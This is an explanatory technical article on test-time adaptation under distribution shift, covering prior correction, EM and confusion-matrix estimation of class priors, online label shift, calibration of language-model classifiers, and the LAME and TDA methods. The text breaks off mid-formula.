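# Adjusting a model's outputs or updating its weights at test time under distribution shift

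## What does it mean to adjust outputs instead of weights?

Test-time adaptation corrects a trained model during use, with unlabelled test inputs and no training data. It is needed because classifiers are trained on one set of examples and then used on another. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, give the example of a self-driving car whose vision model was trained on clear daylight scenes and is then used in snow, fog and glare. Accuracy drops under such a distribution shift, and usually nobody is available to label the new images and retrain the model.

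Output adjustment changes the model's predicted probabilities but keeps all its weights, the numbers it learned in training, fixed. A parameter update changes some of those weights at test time, usually by gradient descent on a loss that needs no labels. Methods that keep a memory, swap the last layer or recompute a few averages fall between the two, and researchers do not agree on how to classify them.

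### From an image to a probability

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, is given a photograph of a dog. Its layers turn the pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. In many networks, some of these are normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each incoming value, divide by a standard deviation, multiply by a scale and add a shift. The scale and shift are trained weights, while the mean and standard deviation are statistics of the data. In ordinary use, a network with batch normalisation takes these statistics from values stored during training.

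The final classifier, typically a single linear layer, converts the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. If the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and the probabilities are 66%, 24% and 10%. The model therefore predicts cat, which is incorrect in this example.

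A correction can be made at almost any point on this path. One option is to clean the photograph before the network processes it, which directly changes neither outputs nor weights and is mostly left aside in what follows. Another is to recompute the normalisation statistics from the test images or retrain weights in any layer, both of which change the features. One could also keep the features and replace the final classifier, or change the outputs of 66, 24 and 10 after the network produces them.

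In the simplest version of the last option, suppose there is reason to think that dogs, relative to the other two animals, are four times as common here as they were in training. Multiplying the dog's probability by four and rescaling so that the total is one gives 38% cat, 56% dog and 6% fox. The top prediction changes from cat to dog, while the features stay the same. Adding 1.39 (the natural logarithm of four) to the dog's logit gives identical probabilities, as does adding 1.39 to the dog's bias term in the final layer, which is one of the model's weights. For this kind of correction, then, the distinction between adjusting outputs and updating weights is partly a matter of where one stores the change.

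Much of the recent work concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by comparing its features with text features computed from each class name. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the logit for a class as the cosine similarity between the image vector and the vector for a prompt containing the class name, divided by a learned temperature. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The text vectors therefore act as the final classifier, so changing the prompt changes the classifier without changing either of CLIP's two encoders.

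### What can change between training and use

The joint distribution of an input x and its label y factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In label shift, the class priors p(y), the share of each class in the population, change while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. For example, a symptom checker might be built when flu is rare and used during an outbreak. People with flu have the same symptoms as before, but there are more of them. Suppose certain symptoms are four times as likely in a patient with flu as in one without. A patient with those symptoms has a 31% probability of having flu if 10% of patients have it, but the same patient has a 73% probability if 40% do. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, name medical screening and fraud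 detection as areas where label shift arises naturally.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not p(y | x). For example, a model that predicts heart disease from age and blood pressure might be trained at a student clinic and then used in a retirement town. The patients in the town are older, but a seventy-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk in both places.

In class-conditional shift, the inputs within a class change. For example, fog makes pictures of pedestrians grey and faint, even if pedestrians are as common as ever. Some papers call this likelihood shift. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) uses that term and contrasts it with prior shift, its term for label shift.

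The categories overlap, which causes some confusion in the literature. Image researchers usually classify fog and noise as covariate shift, because a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, but the same images also meet the definition of class-conditional shift. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) adds a further type, concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but their labels change. Test-time adaptation can do little about concept shift, because if p(x) has not changed, unlabelled inputs contain no evidence of the shift.

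The type of shift affects whether to adjust outputs or weights. Under pure label shift, the features are as informative as before and only the class frequencies the model learned are out of date, so correcting the probabilities can address the problem directly. When fog changes the images themselves, the features used to compute those probabilities may be wrong, so correcting the probabilities may not be enough.

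Most experiments on image classifiers test the fog-like kind of shift. The standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, take the test images of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and the validation images of ImageNet (1,000 classes) and apply 15 types of corruption, such as noise and simulated weather, at five levels of severity. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) reported that an unadapted 26-layer network misclassified 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity. Huang and colleagues found that a mid-sized CLIP model scored 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet and 25.5% on ImageNet-C. Because each benchmark corrupts copies of a fixed set of images, the class shares don't change. Researchers who also want label shift have to resample or reorder the images, for instance by placing images of the same class together, as in the frames of a video. In such a correlated stream, the class shares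 over any short stretch can be far from the overall shares.

### The rules

Wang and colleagues use the name "fully test-time adaptation" for the strict version of the rules, in which the method has only the trained model and the incoming inputs. This excludes ordinary fine-tuning, which needs labels for the new data, and domain adaptation, which needs the old and new data together. It also excludes test-time training, an earlier approach that updates weights during use but requires an extra self-supervised task in the original training. The rules are this strict for practical reasons. A model's owner may release it without its data to save bandwidth, protect privacy or make money, and reprocessing the training set during use may take too much computation.

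Some methods don't follow this strictly. Niu and colleagues describe a "source-light" group that keeps some information about the training data, such as summary statistics of its features. This gives them an advantage over methods without such information, and comparisons between the two need to account for it.

Labels are also unavailable for tuning. A learning rate that suits foggy images may not suit a video stream, and Boudiaf and colleagues point out that choosing the best setting for each situation would require both labels from that situation and advance knowledge of which situation is coming. A deployed system has neither, and without labels it can't measure its own accuracy, so a harmful correction may go unnoticed.

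What a method can do depends partly on whether inputs arrive one at a time or in batches. A method can compute averages over a batch and compare its images with one another. A single image has no others to compare with, so methods for that case often make altered copies of it, for example by cropping, and look at the predictions across the copies. The order of prediction and updating also matters. By default, Tent, the method from Wang and colleagues' paper of the same name, predicts the labels of a batch before updating the weights, so each batch benefits only from earlier updates.

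Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define the field more broadly. They include methods that collect the whole test set and pass over it many times before making any predictions. These methods can optimise for longer, but they are unsuitable when a prediction is needed immediately, such as when a car must brake.

### What a method changes

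Huang and colleagues sort test-time methods by which of two things they change from one input to the next. The first is the model's adaptable parameters, such as prompts or the weights of normalisation layers. The second is an external state, a memory kept outside the model that influences later predictions. Parameter-based methods change the parameters by gradient descent and mostly keep no memory. State-based methods hold the parameters fixed and write to the memory. Inference-based methods change neither, and refine each prediction from the current input alone. Of the 23 methods for CLIP in their main comparison, 11 are parameter-based, eight are state-based and four are inference-based.

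That scheme suits CLIP. For classifiers in general it helps to split the options more finely, with one or two examples of each:

- LAME, the method of Boudiaf and colleagues, corrects the probabilities of a batch by encouraging images with similar features to share a label.
- TDA, a method for CLIP, stores the features of confidently classified test images in a cache and lets later images draw on them.
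- T3A replaces the final classifier with running averages of test features, one set per predicted class.
- Batch-statistics methods recompute the means and variances in normalisation layers from the test data.
- Tent trains the scales and shifts of those layers, which make up less than 1% of the weights, while MEMO trains the whole network on altered copies of one image.

| What changes | Example | Are the features different? | Do trained weights change? |
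|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | LAME | No | No |
| External state | TDA | No | No |
| Final classifier | T3A | No | Last layer only |
| Normalisation statistics | Recomputed means and variances | Yes | No |
| Trained weights | Tent, MEMO | Yes | Yes |

The three middle rows are borderline, and papers classify them differently. Xiao and Snoek put both T3A and TDA under "inference adaptation", meaning that the method computes new model parameters in a single forward pass, while Huang and colleagues count TDA as a method with frozen parameters. Niu and colleagues list T3A under external memory in one place and treat replacing the classifier head as output adjustment in another. Xiao and Snoek give recomputed statistics their own category, defined by the trained parameters staying fixed, but Niu and colleagues discuss them under partial parameter updates. Niu and colleagues note that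 one method can appear under several headings because they describe each method along several axes.

Prompt tuning is similarly hard to classify. TPT, the best-known example, freezes both of CLIP's encoders and runs gradient descent on a few extra tokens in the text prompt. The pretrained weights don't change, but TPT still uses a loss, a learning rate and a backward pass, and Huang and colleagues reasonably call it parameter-based.

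Even LAME, about as pure a case of output adjustment as exists, has no agreed category. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a survey of methods for streaming data, lists it under "Other Approaches", as a departure from the usual practice of adapting the model.

The third column of the table is probably more informative than the labels. T3A discards a trained layer, so it does not meet the strict definition of output adjustment, but it uses the same features as LAME and cannot correct them. Recomputing statistics changes no trained weights, but it does change the input to each later layer, so its effects are closer to Tent's than to LAME's.

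### Starting afresh or carrying changes forward

Whether a method adjusts outputs or weights does not determine how long its corrections last. Liang and colleagues distinguish methods that treat each batch independently from online methods, which use what they learned from earlier batches on the current one. LAME adjusts outputs one batch at a time and keeps nothing, while TDA, which also leaves the weights fixed, carries a growing cache from image to image. MEMO updates every weight in the network but restores the original model before the next input. Niu and colleagues note that Tent's updated weights may persist or reset, depending on the deployment.

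When changes carry over from one input to the next, later predictions can benefit from earlier inputs, but earlier mistakes can also make them worse. Maharana and colleagues study the setting where this risk is greatest, in which the test data pass through a series of conditions, the model isn't told when they change, and it is never reset. They warn that errors in early updates can compound and that the model can gradually lose what it learned in training. A cache avoids that loss because it leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can fill up with wrongly labelled examples or with ones that no longer resemble the current data.

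### A short history

Output adjustment is the older idea. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, dealt with classifiers whose training data misrepresent the real class shares, as happens in case-control studies, where researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include. They used prior correction, which reweights the predicted probabilities by the ratio of new to old class priors. Royer and Lampert (2015), in *Classifier Adaptation at Prediction Time*, studied streams of images whose class shares vary over time, and argued that a classifier could exploit this correlation over time without retraining. Attention then moved to updating weights. Tent, a 2020 preprint usually cited as a 2021 paper, showed that a few gradient steps on unlabelled images could sharply reduce errors on corrupted ones, and many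 variants followed. LAME, which Boudiaf and colleagues proposed in 2022, was in part a reaction to this work. They reported that weight-updating methods did well only in narrow experimental set-ups and sometimes failed catastrophically outside them, and they proposed correcting the output and leaving the network unchanged. Research on weight updating still grew. Maharana and colleagues count 19 publications on its continual form and related topics in 2022, and 217 in 2025.

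## How can predictions be corrected when class frequencies change?

When only the class priors change, a short formula converts a classifier's old probabilities into new ones, and the result is exact if the old probabilities were correct. The formula requires the new class priors, which rarely come with the test data, so most research on label shift is about estimating them.

### When the new frequencies are known

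Write p_old for probabilities in the training population and p_new for probabilities in the population where the classifier is now in use. By Bayes' rule, the probability we want is

p_new(y | x) = p(x | y) × p_new(y) / p_new(x).

Under label shift p(x | y) is the same in both populations, so we can get it from the training side, where Bayes' rule gives p(x | y) = p_old(y | x) × p_old(x) / p_old(y). Substituting this in,

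p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × [p_old(x) / p_new(x)].

The last factor doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The resulting method, prior correction, multiplies each class's predicted probability by the ratio of that class's new prior to its old one, then normalises.

For example, suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of two classes, and class 1 now makes up 90% of the population. The classifier gives an item probabilities of (0.4, 0.6), so it predicts class 2. The ratios of new to training frequency are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for class 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for class 2. Multiplying the probabilities by these ratios gives 0.72 and 0.12, and dividing by their sum gives (0.857, 0.143). The item still looks more like class 2, by 1.5 to 1, but class 1 is now nine times as common, so the corrected prediction is class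 1.

Correcting for known class priors can help a lot on naturally unbalanced data. In *Improving CNN classifiers by estimating test-time priors*, Sulc and Matas (2018) trained image networks on datasets with far more photographs of some species than others, then tested them on balanced sets. Prior correction raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on 8,142 species of plants, animals and fungi, and by 3.9 points on a separate dataset of nearly 1,400 species of fungi.

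Correcting a network's predictions for new class priors can work better than retraining it, even though retraining can also change the features. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) compared the two in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, using known new priors. A network trained on a skewed version of ImageNet scored 34.3% on a balanced test set, and prior correction raised this to 37.3%. A network retrained with balanced sampling scored 30.0%. Correction also beat retraining on their other datasets, although they ran each retraining only once.

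They also found that estimating the old priors by averaging the network's own predictions over the training set usually worked better than counting the training labels. On Places365, a scene-recognition dataset, correction gave 33.0% with average predictions and 28.0% with label counts. This is likely because the formula has to remove the priors the network learned, which can differ from the counts.

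Knowing the true class shares is useful even if the shift isn't pure label shift. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, adjust predictions so that the average probability for each class equals that class's share. Suppose a fraud detector gives an average fraud probability of 30% when 20% of transactions are fraudulent. One method subtracts 0.1 from every fraud probability and adds it to the other class. Another multiplies the probabilities by class weights and normalises them, with the weights chosen so that the average fraud probability is 20%. Whatever caused the mismatch, subtraction always lowers the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities, and multiplication always lowers log loss, which penalises a low probability on the true class. However, each method can make the other score worse, and subtraction can turn 0.05 into −0.05. For each loss in the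 family that includes these two, Heiser and colleagues construct a version of the adjustment that keeps probabilities between zero and one. The guarantee assumes exact class shares, though approximate ones usually still helped in their experiments.

### Estimating the frequencies with EM

If the new priors are unknown, they can be estimated by averaging the classifier's predictions on the test data. This estimate is biased towards the old priors because each prediction is based on them. Prior correction would remove the bias, but it requires knowing the new priors.

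Saerens and colleagues get around this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating quantities when some of the data, here the labels, are hidden. It works as follows:

1. Set the estimated new priors equal to the training priors.
2. Apply prior correction to every test prediction, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected predictions over the test set, and take the averages as the new estimate.
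4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

No round lowers the likelihood of the test inputs, meaning how probable those inputs would be in a population with the estimated class shares. That seems to call for a model of the inputs themselves, which for photographs would be very hard to build. But dividing a predicted probability by the old prior gives p(x | y), up to a factor that is the same for every class. So EM can maximise

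Σ_i log Σ_k P_k × p_old(k | x_i) / p_old(k),

where P_k is the estimated new prior of class k and i runs over the test items. As *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) puts it, the procedure is maximum-likelihood estimation with the classifier's outputs in place of the true probabilities, which also means that badly calibrated outputs can lead it astray.

Saerens and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, using a small neural network trained on two equally common classes. When class 1 made up only 10% of a 1,000-item test set, EM estimated its share at 14.7%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true priors. The gains shrank as the test priors approached the training priors, and when the two were equal, correction lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. They then used three small medical datasets, with equal classes in training and a 20/80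 split in testing. EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders. For breast cancer, where the classifier had little room to improve, accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.0%.

These results are from 2002 and used tiny networks, but the procedure also works on much larger problems. Sipka and colleagues trained a network on the balanced Places365 data and tested it on a heavily skewed selection of the same scenes. Accuracy was 58.2% without correction, 82.6% with EM and 88.1% with the true priors. Few methods gain 24 points, as EM did here, without changing the network's weights. However, the skew was extreme, and the researchers created it by resampling, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held.

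### Estimating the frequencies from the classifier's mistakes

Another approach estimates the class frequencies by counting the classifier's decisions, without using its predicted probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 80% of the time on each class, and it assigns 62% of the test items to class 1. If q is the true share of class 1, then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.62, so q = 0.7. The classifier's errors pulled the observed share towards one half, and we can correct for this because we know its error rates.

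For k classes the error rates form a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Statisticians used the method long before deep learning, and Saerens and colleagues treated it as the standard procedure that EM had to beat. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, gave it modern error bounds and the name Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). Let C be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of labelled hold-out items that the classifier puts in class i and that truly belong to class j. Let μ be the vector of shares it assigns to each class on the unlabelled test data. Then the ratios of new to old priors are

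w = C⁻¹ μ,

and these are exactly the ratios that prior correction needs. Lipton and colleagues themselves used the ratios to retrain the classifier on reweighted examples, but one can equally plug them into the formula and leave the weights alone.

The estimate requires label shift, at least some training examples of every class that appears in the test data, and an invertible C. C isn't invertible if, for example, the classifier responds to cats and foxes in exactly the same way, since its answers then can't be used to work out how many of each there are. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be accurate or calibrated, and a biased classifier can still give a good estimate as long as its biases are the same on the hold-out data and the test data. The hold-out data must be labelled and come from the training distribution, so the method needs at least a stored confusion matrix in addition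 to the model, while EM needs only the old priors.

Even when C is invertible, the correction can amplify errors. In the two-class example, an error in the observed share is multiplied by 1/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 1.7. If the classifier were right only 55% of the time, the multiplier would be ten. More generally, Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error in w by a quantity that grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C, and shrinks roughly in proportion to the numbers of hold-out and test items. For a class that the classifier never predicts, they suggest building C from average predicted probabilities instead of decisions (a "soft" confusion matrix), or merging classes until the matrix becomes invertible.

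Sampling noise can also produce impossible estimates of the class priors. In an example from Sipka and colleagues, a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes happens to assign every test item to class 1. Solving the equations then gives priors of 4/3 and −1/3. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero, while Sipka and colleagues search among valid priors for the ones that make the observed decisions most likely.

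With a thousand classes this matters a great deal. On the skewed ImageNet task, where the uncorrected network scored 34.3%, Sipka and colleagues got these results:

| How the new priors were obtained | Accuracy on the balanced test set |
|---|---|
| No correction | 34.3% |
| Inverting the confusion matrix | 19.0% |
| EM | 34.6% |
| Most likely valid priors, soft confusion matrix | 35.9% |
| True priors | 37.3% |

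Plain inversion nearly halved the accuracy. EM barely helped, and the best estimator in the table recovered only about half of the available gain. A regularised version of that estimator, of a kind described below, reached 36.6% accuracy, about three quarters of the gain. By contrast, in the two-class experiments of Saerens and colleagues, EM estimated the priors somewhat better than inversion, but the accuracies hardly differed. The number of classes relative to the amount of data seems to explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

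### Too little data

EM can't return a negative prior, but on a small sample its estimate can drift too far toward one class. For example, suppose a classifier trained with equal class priors gives four test items class-1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The first estimate of the class-1 prior is their average, 0.65. Correcting the four predictions with this prior gives 0.94, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.44, which average about 0.75. Correcting with 0.75 raises the fourth item's probability to 0.56, which changes its predicted class, and the next estimate of the prior is 0.82.

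The estimate continues to rise until it reaches 1. The estimated frequency of class 2 is then 0, so EM assigns the fourth item to class 1 with certainty, even though the classifier had given it a 70% probability of being class 2. The calculation is correct, because a population made up entirely of class 1 gives these four items their highest likelihood, about 2.07 times the likelihood under equal priors. But the result is unreliable, because four items are very weak evidence and EM returns only the best-fitting value.

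Saerens and colleagues give a test that would have caught this. They take twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and compare it with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of classes. Here the statistic is 2 × ln 2.07 ≈ 1.46, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the predictions would be left alone. That is sensible, although the test relies on a large-sample approximation and is only a rough guide with four items.

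Another remedy is regularisation, which means pulling the estimate towards a reasonable default. Sulc and Matas do this with a Dirichlet distribution over the possible sets of class shares. Setting its parameter α above 1 makes shares near zero implausible. They find the best estimate by gradient ascent on the priors, but adding α − 1 imaginary items of each class to the average in step 3 of EM reaches the same optimum. With α = 3, the four-item example gets two imaginary items per class. The class-1 prior then settles at 0.61 instead of 1, and the fourth item's probability of class 1 ends at 0.40, so it stays in class 2.

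On the fungi dataset, plain EM lowered accuracy, while the regularised estimate raised it by 1.8 points. On PlantCLEF 2017, a plant-recognition challenge, plain EM gained 3.4 points and the regularised version 2.8. Many of the challenge's species never appeared in the test set, so their true shares were zero, but the regularisation kept their estimated shares above zero. The gap was larger in the skewed Places365 test where EM reached 82.6%. Sipka and colleagues measured 77.0% there for the method of Sulc and Matas, and their own Dirichlet versions did slightly worse.

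The default is therefore a substantive assumption. A symmetric Dirichlet distribution pulls the estimate towards equal class shares. RLLS, a regularised variant of BBSE described in *A Unified View*, penalises the distance between the prior ratios and 1, so it pulls the estimate towards the training shares, meaning no shift. For a disease that affected 1% of the training population, the two defaults are 50% and 1%. The 1% default looks safer when the class shares may not have changed in deployment.

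The amount of data needed to estimate the new class priors depends on the number of classes and on how well the classifier separates them. With two classes, Saerens and colleagues saw little deterioration when they cut the test set from 1,000 items to 100. Sulc and Matas re-estimated the priors as plant images arrived one by one, and needed about 1,000 images before the corrected predictions were clearly better than the uncorrected ones. Sipka and colleagues found that EM did slightly better than their confusion-matrix method on small samples, and they advise against estimating priors from extremely small samples.

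More data doesn't always make prior estimation work. On Webvision, a set of images collected from the web, every estimator that Sulc and Matas tried lowered accuracy. To check whether EM was overfitting, they estimated the priors on half of the test set and tracked the likelihood on the other half. The likelihood kept rising on both halves while accuracy kept falling, so a higher likelihood did not mean better priors. They suspect the cause is mislabelled training images, since only about 66% of the training set seems to match its labels.

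### When the frequencies keep drifting

EM and BBSE, as described so far, estimate one set of priors from one batch of data. But the share of flu among patients with a fever changes from week to week. One could re-estimate the priors from only the most recent items, but Lipton and colleagues point out that a shorter window makes the estimate noisier, while a longer one includes data from when the priors were different.

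Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, showed that even a single unlabelled item is informative about the class priors. For the earlier classifier, which is right 80% of the time on each class, the estimate of the priors is (4/3, −1/3) when it answers "class 1" and (−1/3, 4/3) when it answers "class 2". Neither estimate can be correct by itself, since a class's share must lie between 0 and 1, but the estimates are right on average. If the true class-1 share is 0.7, the classifier answers "class 1" 62% of the time, so the average estimate of that share is 0.62 × 4/3 − 0.38 × 1/3 = 0.7. An algorithm that moves a little in response to each estimate can therefore follow the priors without seeing a label.

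The main algorithm keeps the network fixed and learns only the vector of new priors in the correction formula. After each item, it takes a small gradient step to reduce the estimated error rate, then moves the vector to the nearest valid set of priors. Its guarantee bounds the regret, which is the gap between the algorithm's average error and that of the best single reweighting for the entire stream, chosen with knowledge of how the priors would move. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T items, so four times as many items halve it.

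The best single reweighting can be a very weak comparator. Suppose a classifier trained on equally frequent classes is applied to a stream in which class 1 makes up 90% of the items for six months and 10% for the next six. The classes are equally frequent over the whole year, so the best single reweighting leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and an algorithm could satisfy the guarantee while doing no better than the original model.

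Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, make this objection and instead compare against the best model for each round. No algorithm can keep the resulting gap, called dynamic regret, small if the priors change arbitrarily, so their bound depends on V_T, the sum of the changes in the priors from one round to the next. Total excess loss grows at most in proportion to V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so the average per round is at most proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3). If the priors change a few times and then stay fixed, the average excess shrinks towards zero. If they keep changing by the same amount every round, V_T grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average doesn't shrink. Up to constants, no algorithm can have a better worst-case bound. Their algorithm works without V_T being known in advance, because it runs several learners with different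 settings and shifts weight towards those that perform well. A second algorithm uses past data as a hint for the next update, which gives a tighter bound when the drift has a pattern, such as a seasonal cycle.

In their proof, Wu and colleagues assume that the error rate is a convex function of the reweighting vector, so that gradient steps can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. They report that this is approximately true in their experiments. Bai and colleagues reply that the assumption can hardly hold, because the final decision picks the largest probability and so changes in jumps. Their own proof uses a convex loss instead of the error rate. Their estimates of that loss from unlabelled data may not be convex, but they are right on average, and the proof needs only the expected loss to be convex.

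A drawback of their algorithm is that it updates the model's parameters, even though reweighting the outputs would in principle be enough for pure label shift. The loss has to be convex in those parameters, so the method suits a linear classifier on fixed features but not training a whole deep network. It also needs labelled training data, or a compressed summary of them, during use. Wu and colleagues' method needs a labelled hold-out set to estimate error rates, so neither method would qualify under the strictest rules for test-time adaptation.

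Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, reduced the problem to online regression, in which the algorithm tracks the drifting class frequencies from noisy estimates. They obtained optimal dynamic regret without knowing the amount of drift.

The measured gains are more modest than the theory suggests. Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated drift in CIFAR-10 and on real drift in the subject categories of scientific papers over the years. The algorithms consistently matched or beat the best fixed reweighting, and the gradient method had the highest average accuracy across the patterns of drift. Baby and colleagues report improvements that are often between 1% and 3%.

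### The same correction in language models

Language models used as classifiers have a related problem, though it does not come from class shares in training data. To sort film reviews, for example, someone can give a model a few labelled examples in the prompt, add a new review, and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. These probabilities depend partly on the prompt's wording and choice of examples, so the model may favour "positive" even before it processes the new review.

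Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). It measures this bias by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". If the model gives 70% to "positive" and 30% to "negative", the method divides later probabilities by 0.7 and 0.3 and normalises. A review that scored (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.39, 0.61), and the prediction changes to negative. This is prior correction with old priors of (0.7, 0.3) and new priors of (0.5, 0.5). In experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3, the method raised average accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points.

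Batch calibration, from a 2023 paper of that name by Zhou, Wan and colleagues, uses real inputs instead of the meaningless one. It averages the model's predictions over a batch of test items and divides each prediction by that average. This avoids the need for a neutral input, which may itself be biased, but requires an assumption about the batch.

Suppose the average prediction over a batch of reviews is 85% positive. Batch calibration treats this average as bias in the prompt. It divides each class's probability by its batch average and rescales, so a review that scored 60% positive drops to 21%. EM, starting from equal priors, treats the same average as evidence that most of the reviews really are positive. It multiplies instead of dividing, so the same review rises to 89% after one round. If half the reviews are positive, batch calibration moves the predictions in the right direction,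 but if 85% are, it introduces an error. The predictions alone aren't enough to tell which is the case, but a small labelled sample or outside knowledge of how many reviews tend to be positive could be.

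## How can other test inputs improve a prediction while the weights stay fixed?

Prior correction multiplies every prediction by the same class weights. A network's features allow a correction specific to each input. If an image could be a cat or a dog, and its features are close to those of several clear photographs of dogs, it is probably a dog. The methods in this section make such comparisons without changing the features. They take the comparison images from the current batch or a record of earlier inputs, and if there is only one image, they make altered copies of it.

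### Comparing the images in a batch

LAME, the method of Boudiaf and colleagues, corrects all the predictions in a batch together. Let q_i be the model's probabilities for image i, z_i the corrected probabilities, and w_ij the affinity between images i and j, a number that is larger when their features are closer. LAME looks for the z's that minimise

Σ_i KL(z_i ‖ q_i) − ½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij (z_i · z_j),

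where each z_i must sum to one. The KL divergence is zero when z_i equals q_i and grows as the two move apart, so the first part keeps the corrections close to the model's predictions. By itself it would leave every prediction unchanged. The dot product z_i · z_j is 1 if both images certainly belong to the same class and 0 if they certainly belong to different ones, so the second part rewards agreement between images with similar features. It also rewards confidence, since two predictions of (0.5, 0.5) agree perfectly but have a dot product of only 0.5. (Boudiaf and colleagues print the objective without the ½, but their update matches this version. The difference only rescales the affinities.)

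Starting from z = q, LAME repeats the update

z_ik ← q_ik × exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk), then normalise over the classes k.

This adds to the logit of each class the total probability that the image's neighbours currently give that class, weighted by affinity.

For example, suppose three images have predictions (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.55), and every affinity is 1, including each image's affinity with itself. The class-1 probabilities sum to 2.15 and the class-2 probabilities to 0.85. The third image's odds of class 1 are 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, and the update multiplies them by exp(2.15 − 0.85) = 3.67. The new odds are 3.0, so the image's prediction becomes about (0.75, 0.25), which changes its predicted class from 2 to 1. Repeating the update moves the prediction to about (0.93, 0.07).

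With equal affinities, all three images get the same class weights, so this is a kind of prior correction. One round of EM from equal priors would multiply the odds by 2.15/0.85, or about 2.5. When affinities differ, each image gets its own class weights, which depend on the images most like it.

The proof of convergence requires the affinity matrix to be positive semi-definite, meaning that Σ_ij w_ij a_i a_j is at least zero for any real numbers a_i. The agreement part of the objective is then concave, so it never rises above its tangent. Each round replaces this part with its tangent at the current z's, which gives an upper bound that equals the objective there. The update minimizes this bound exactly, so the objective can't increase. The objective also has a lower limit, so its value must converge, though possibly at a local minimum.

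If the affinity matrix is not positive semi-definite, the updates can cycle without converging. Suppose two images have an affinity of 5 with each other and 0 with themselves, and their initial predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). After one round, each image's prediction gives about 86% probability to the other image's initial class. After the next round, both have switched back, and the predictions keep swapping. If each image also has an affinity of 5 with itself, the matrix is positive semi-definite and the predictions don't change.

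In their experiments, Boudiaf and colleagues set the affinity w_ij to 1 if image i is among the one, three or five nearest neighbours of image j, and to 0 otherwise. The resulting matrix may not be positive semi-definite, so the proof doesn't automatically cover the version they tested. Using the dot product of the two images' feature vectors instead always gives a positive semi-definite matrix, and it performed about as well.

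LAME helps when neighbours share a class. If the three images above are frames from a video of one animal, moving the third into class 1 is probably right. But if the third image shows a fox that resembles the dogs in the other two images, LAME replaces a correct prediction with a wrong, more confident one.

In a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has only about a 6% chance of sharing its class with at least one other image, so its nearest neighbour is almost always from another class. The damage is limited, because one neighbour with an affinity of 1 can multiply the odds between two classes by at most e, about 2.7, which isn't enough to overturn a prediction of 75% to 25%. This may partly explain why LAME made little difference on shuffled, balanced data. *Online Gaussian Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* points out that later batch methods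 for CLIP also need several images per class.

### Storing earlier images

A method that stores information from earlier inputs doesn't need a suitable neighbour in the current batch. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Karmanov et al., 2024) introduced TDA, which keeps a cache of features for CLIP and processes images one at a time.

TDA stores test images using CLIP's own prediction as a pseudo-label, which stands in for the true label. Each class has a queue with a few places. If the queue for the predicted class has room, TDA adds the image's features and pseudo-label. If the queue is full, TDA compares the entropies of the images' predictions, which measure how evenly each prediction spreads its probability over the classes. The new image replaces the stored image with the highest entropy only if its own entropy is lower. For example, if the dog queue holds three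 images with entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, a new "dog" with an entropy of 0.3 replaces the image with 0.4.

The read rule compares the current image with every stored one. If their cosine similarity is s, TDA adds

α × exp(−β(1 − s))

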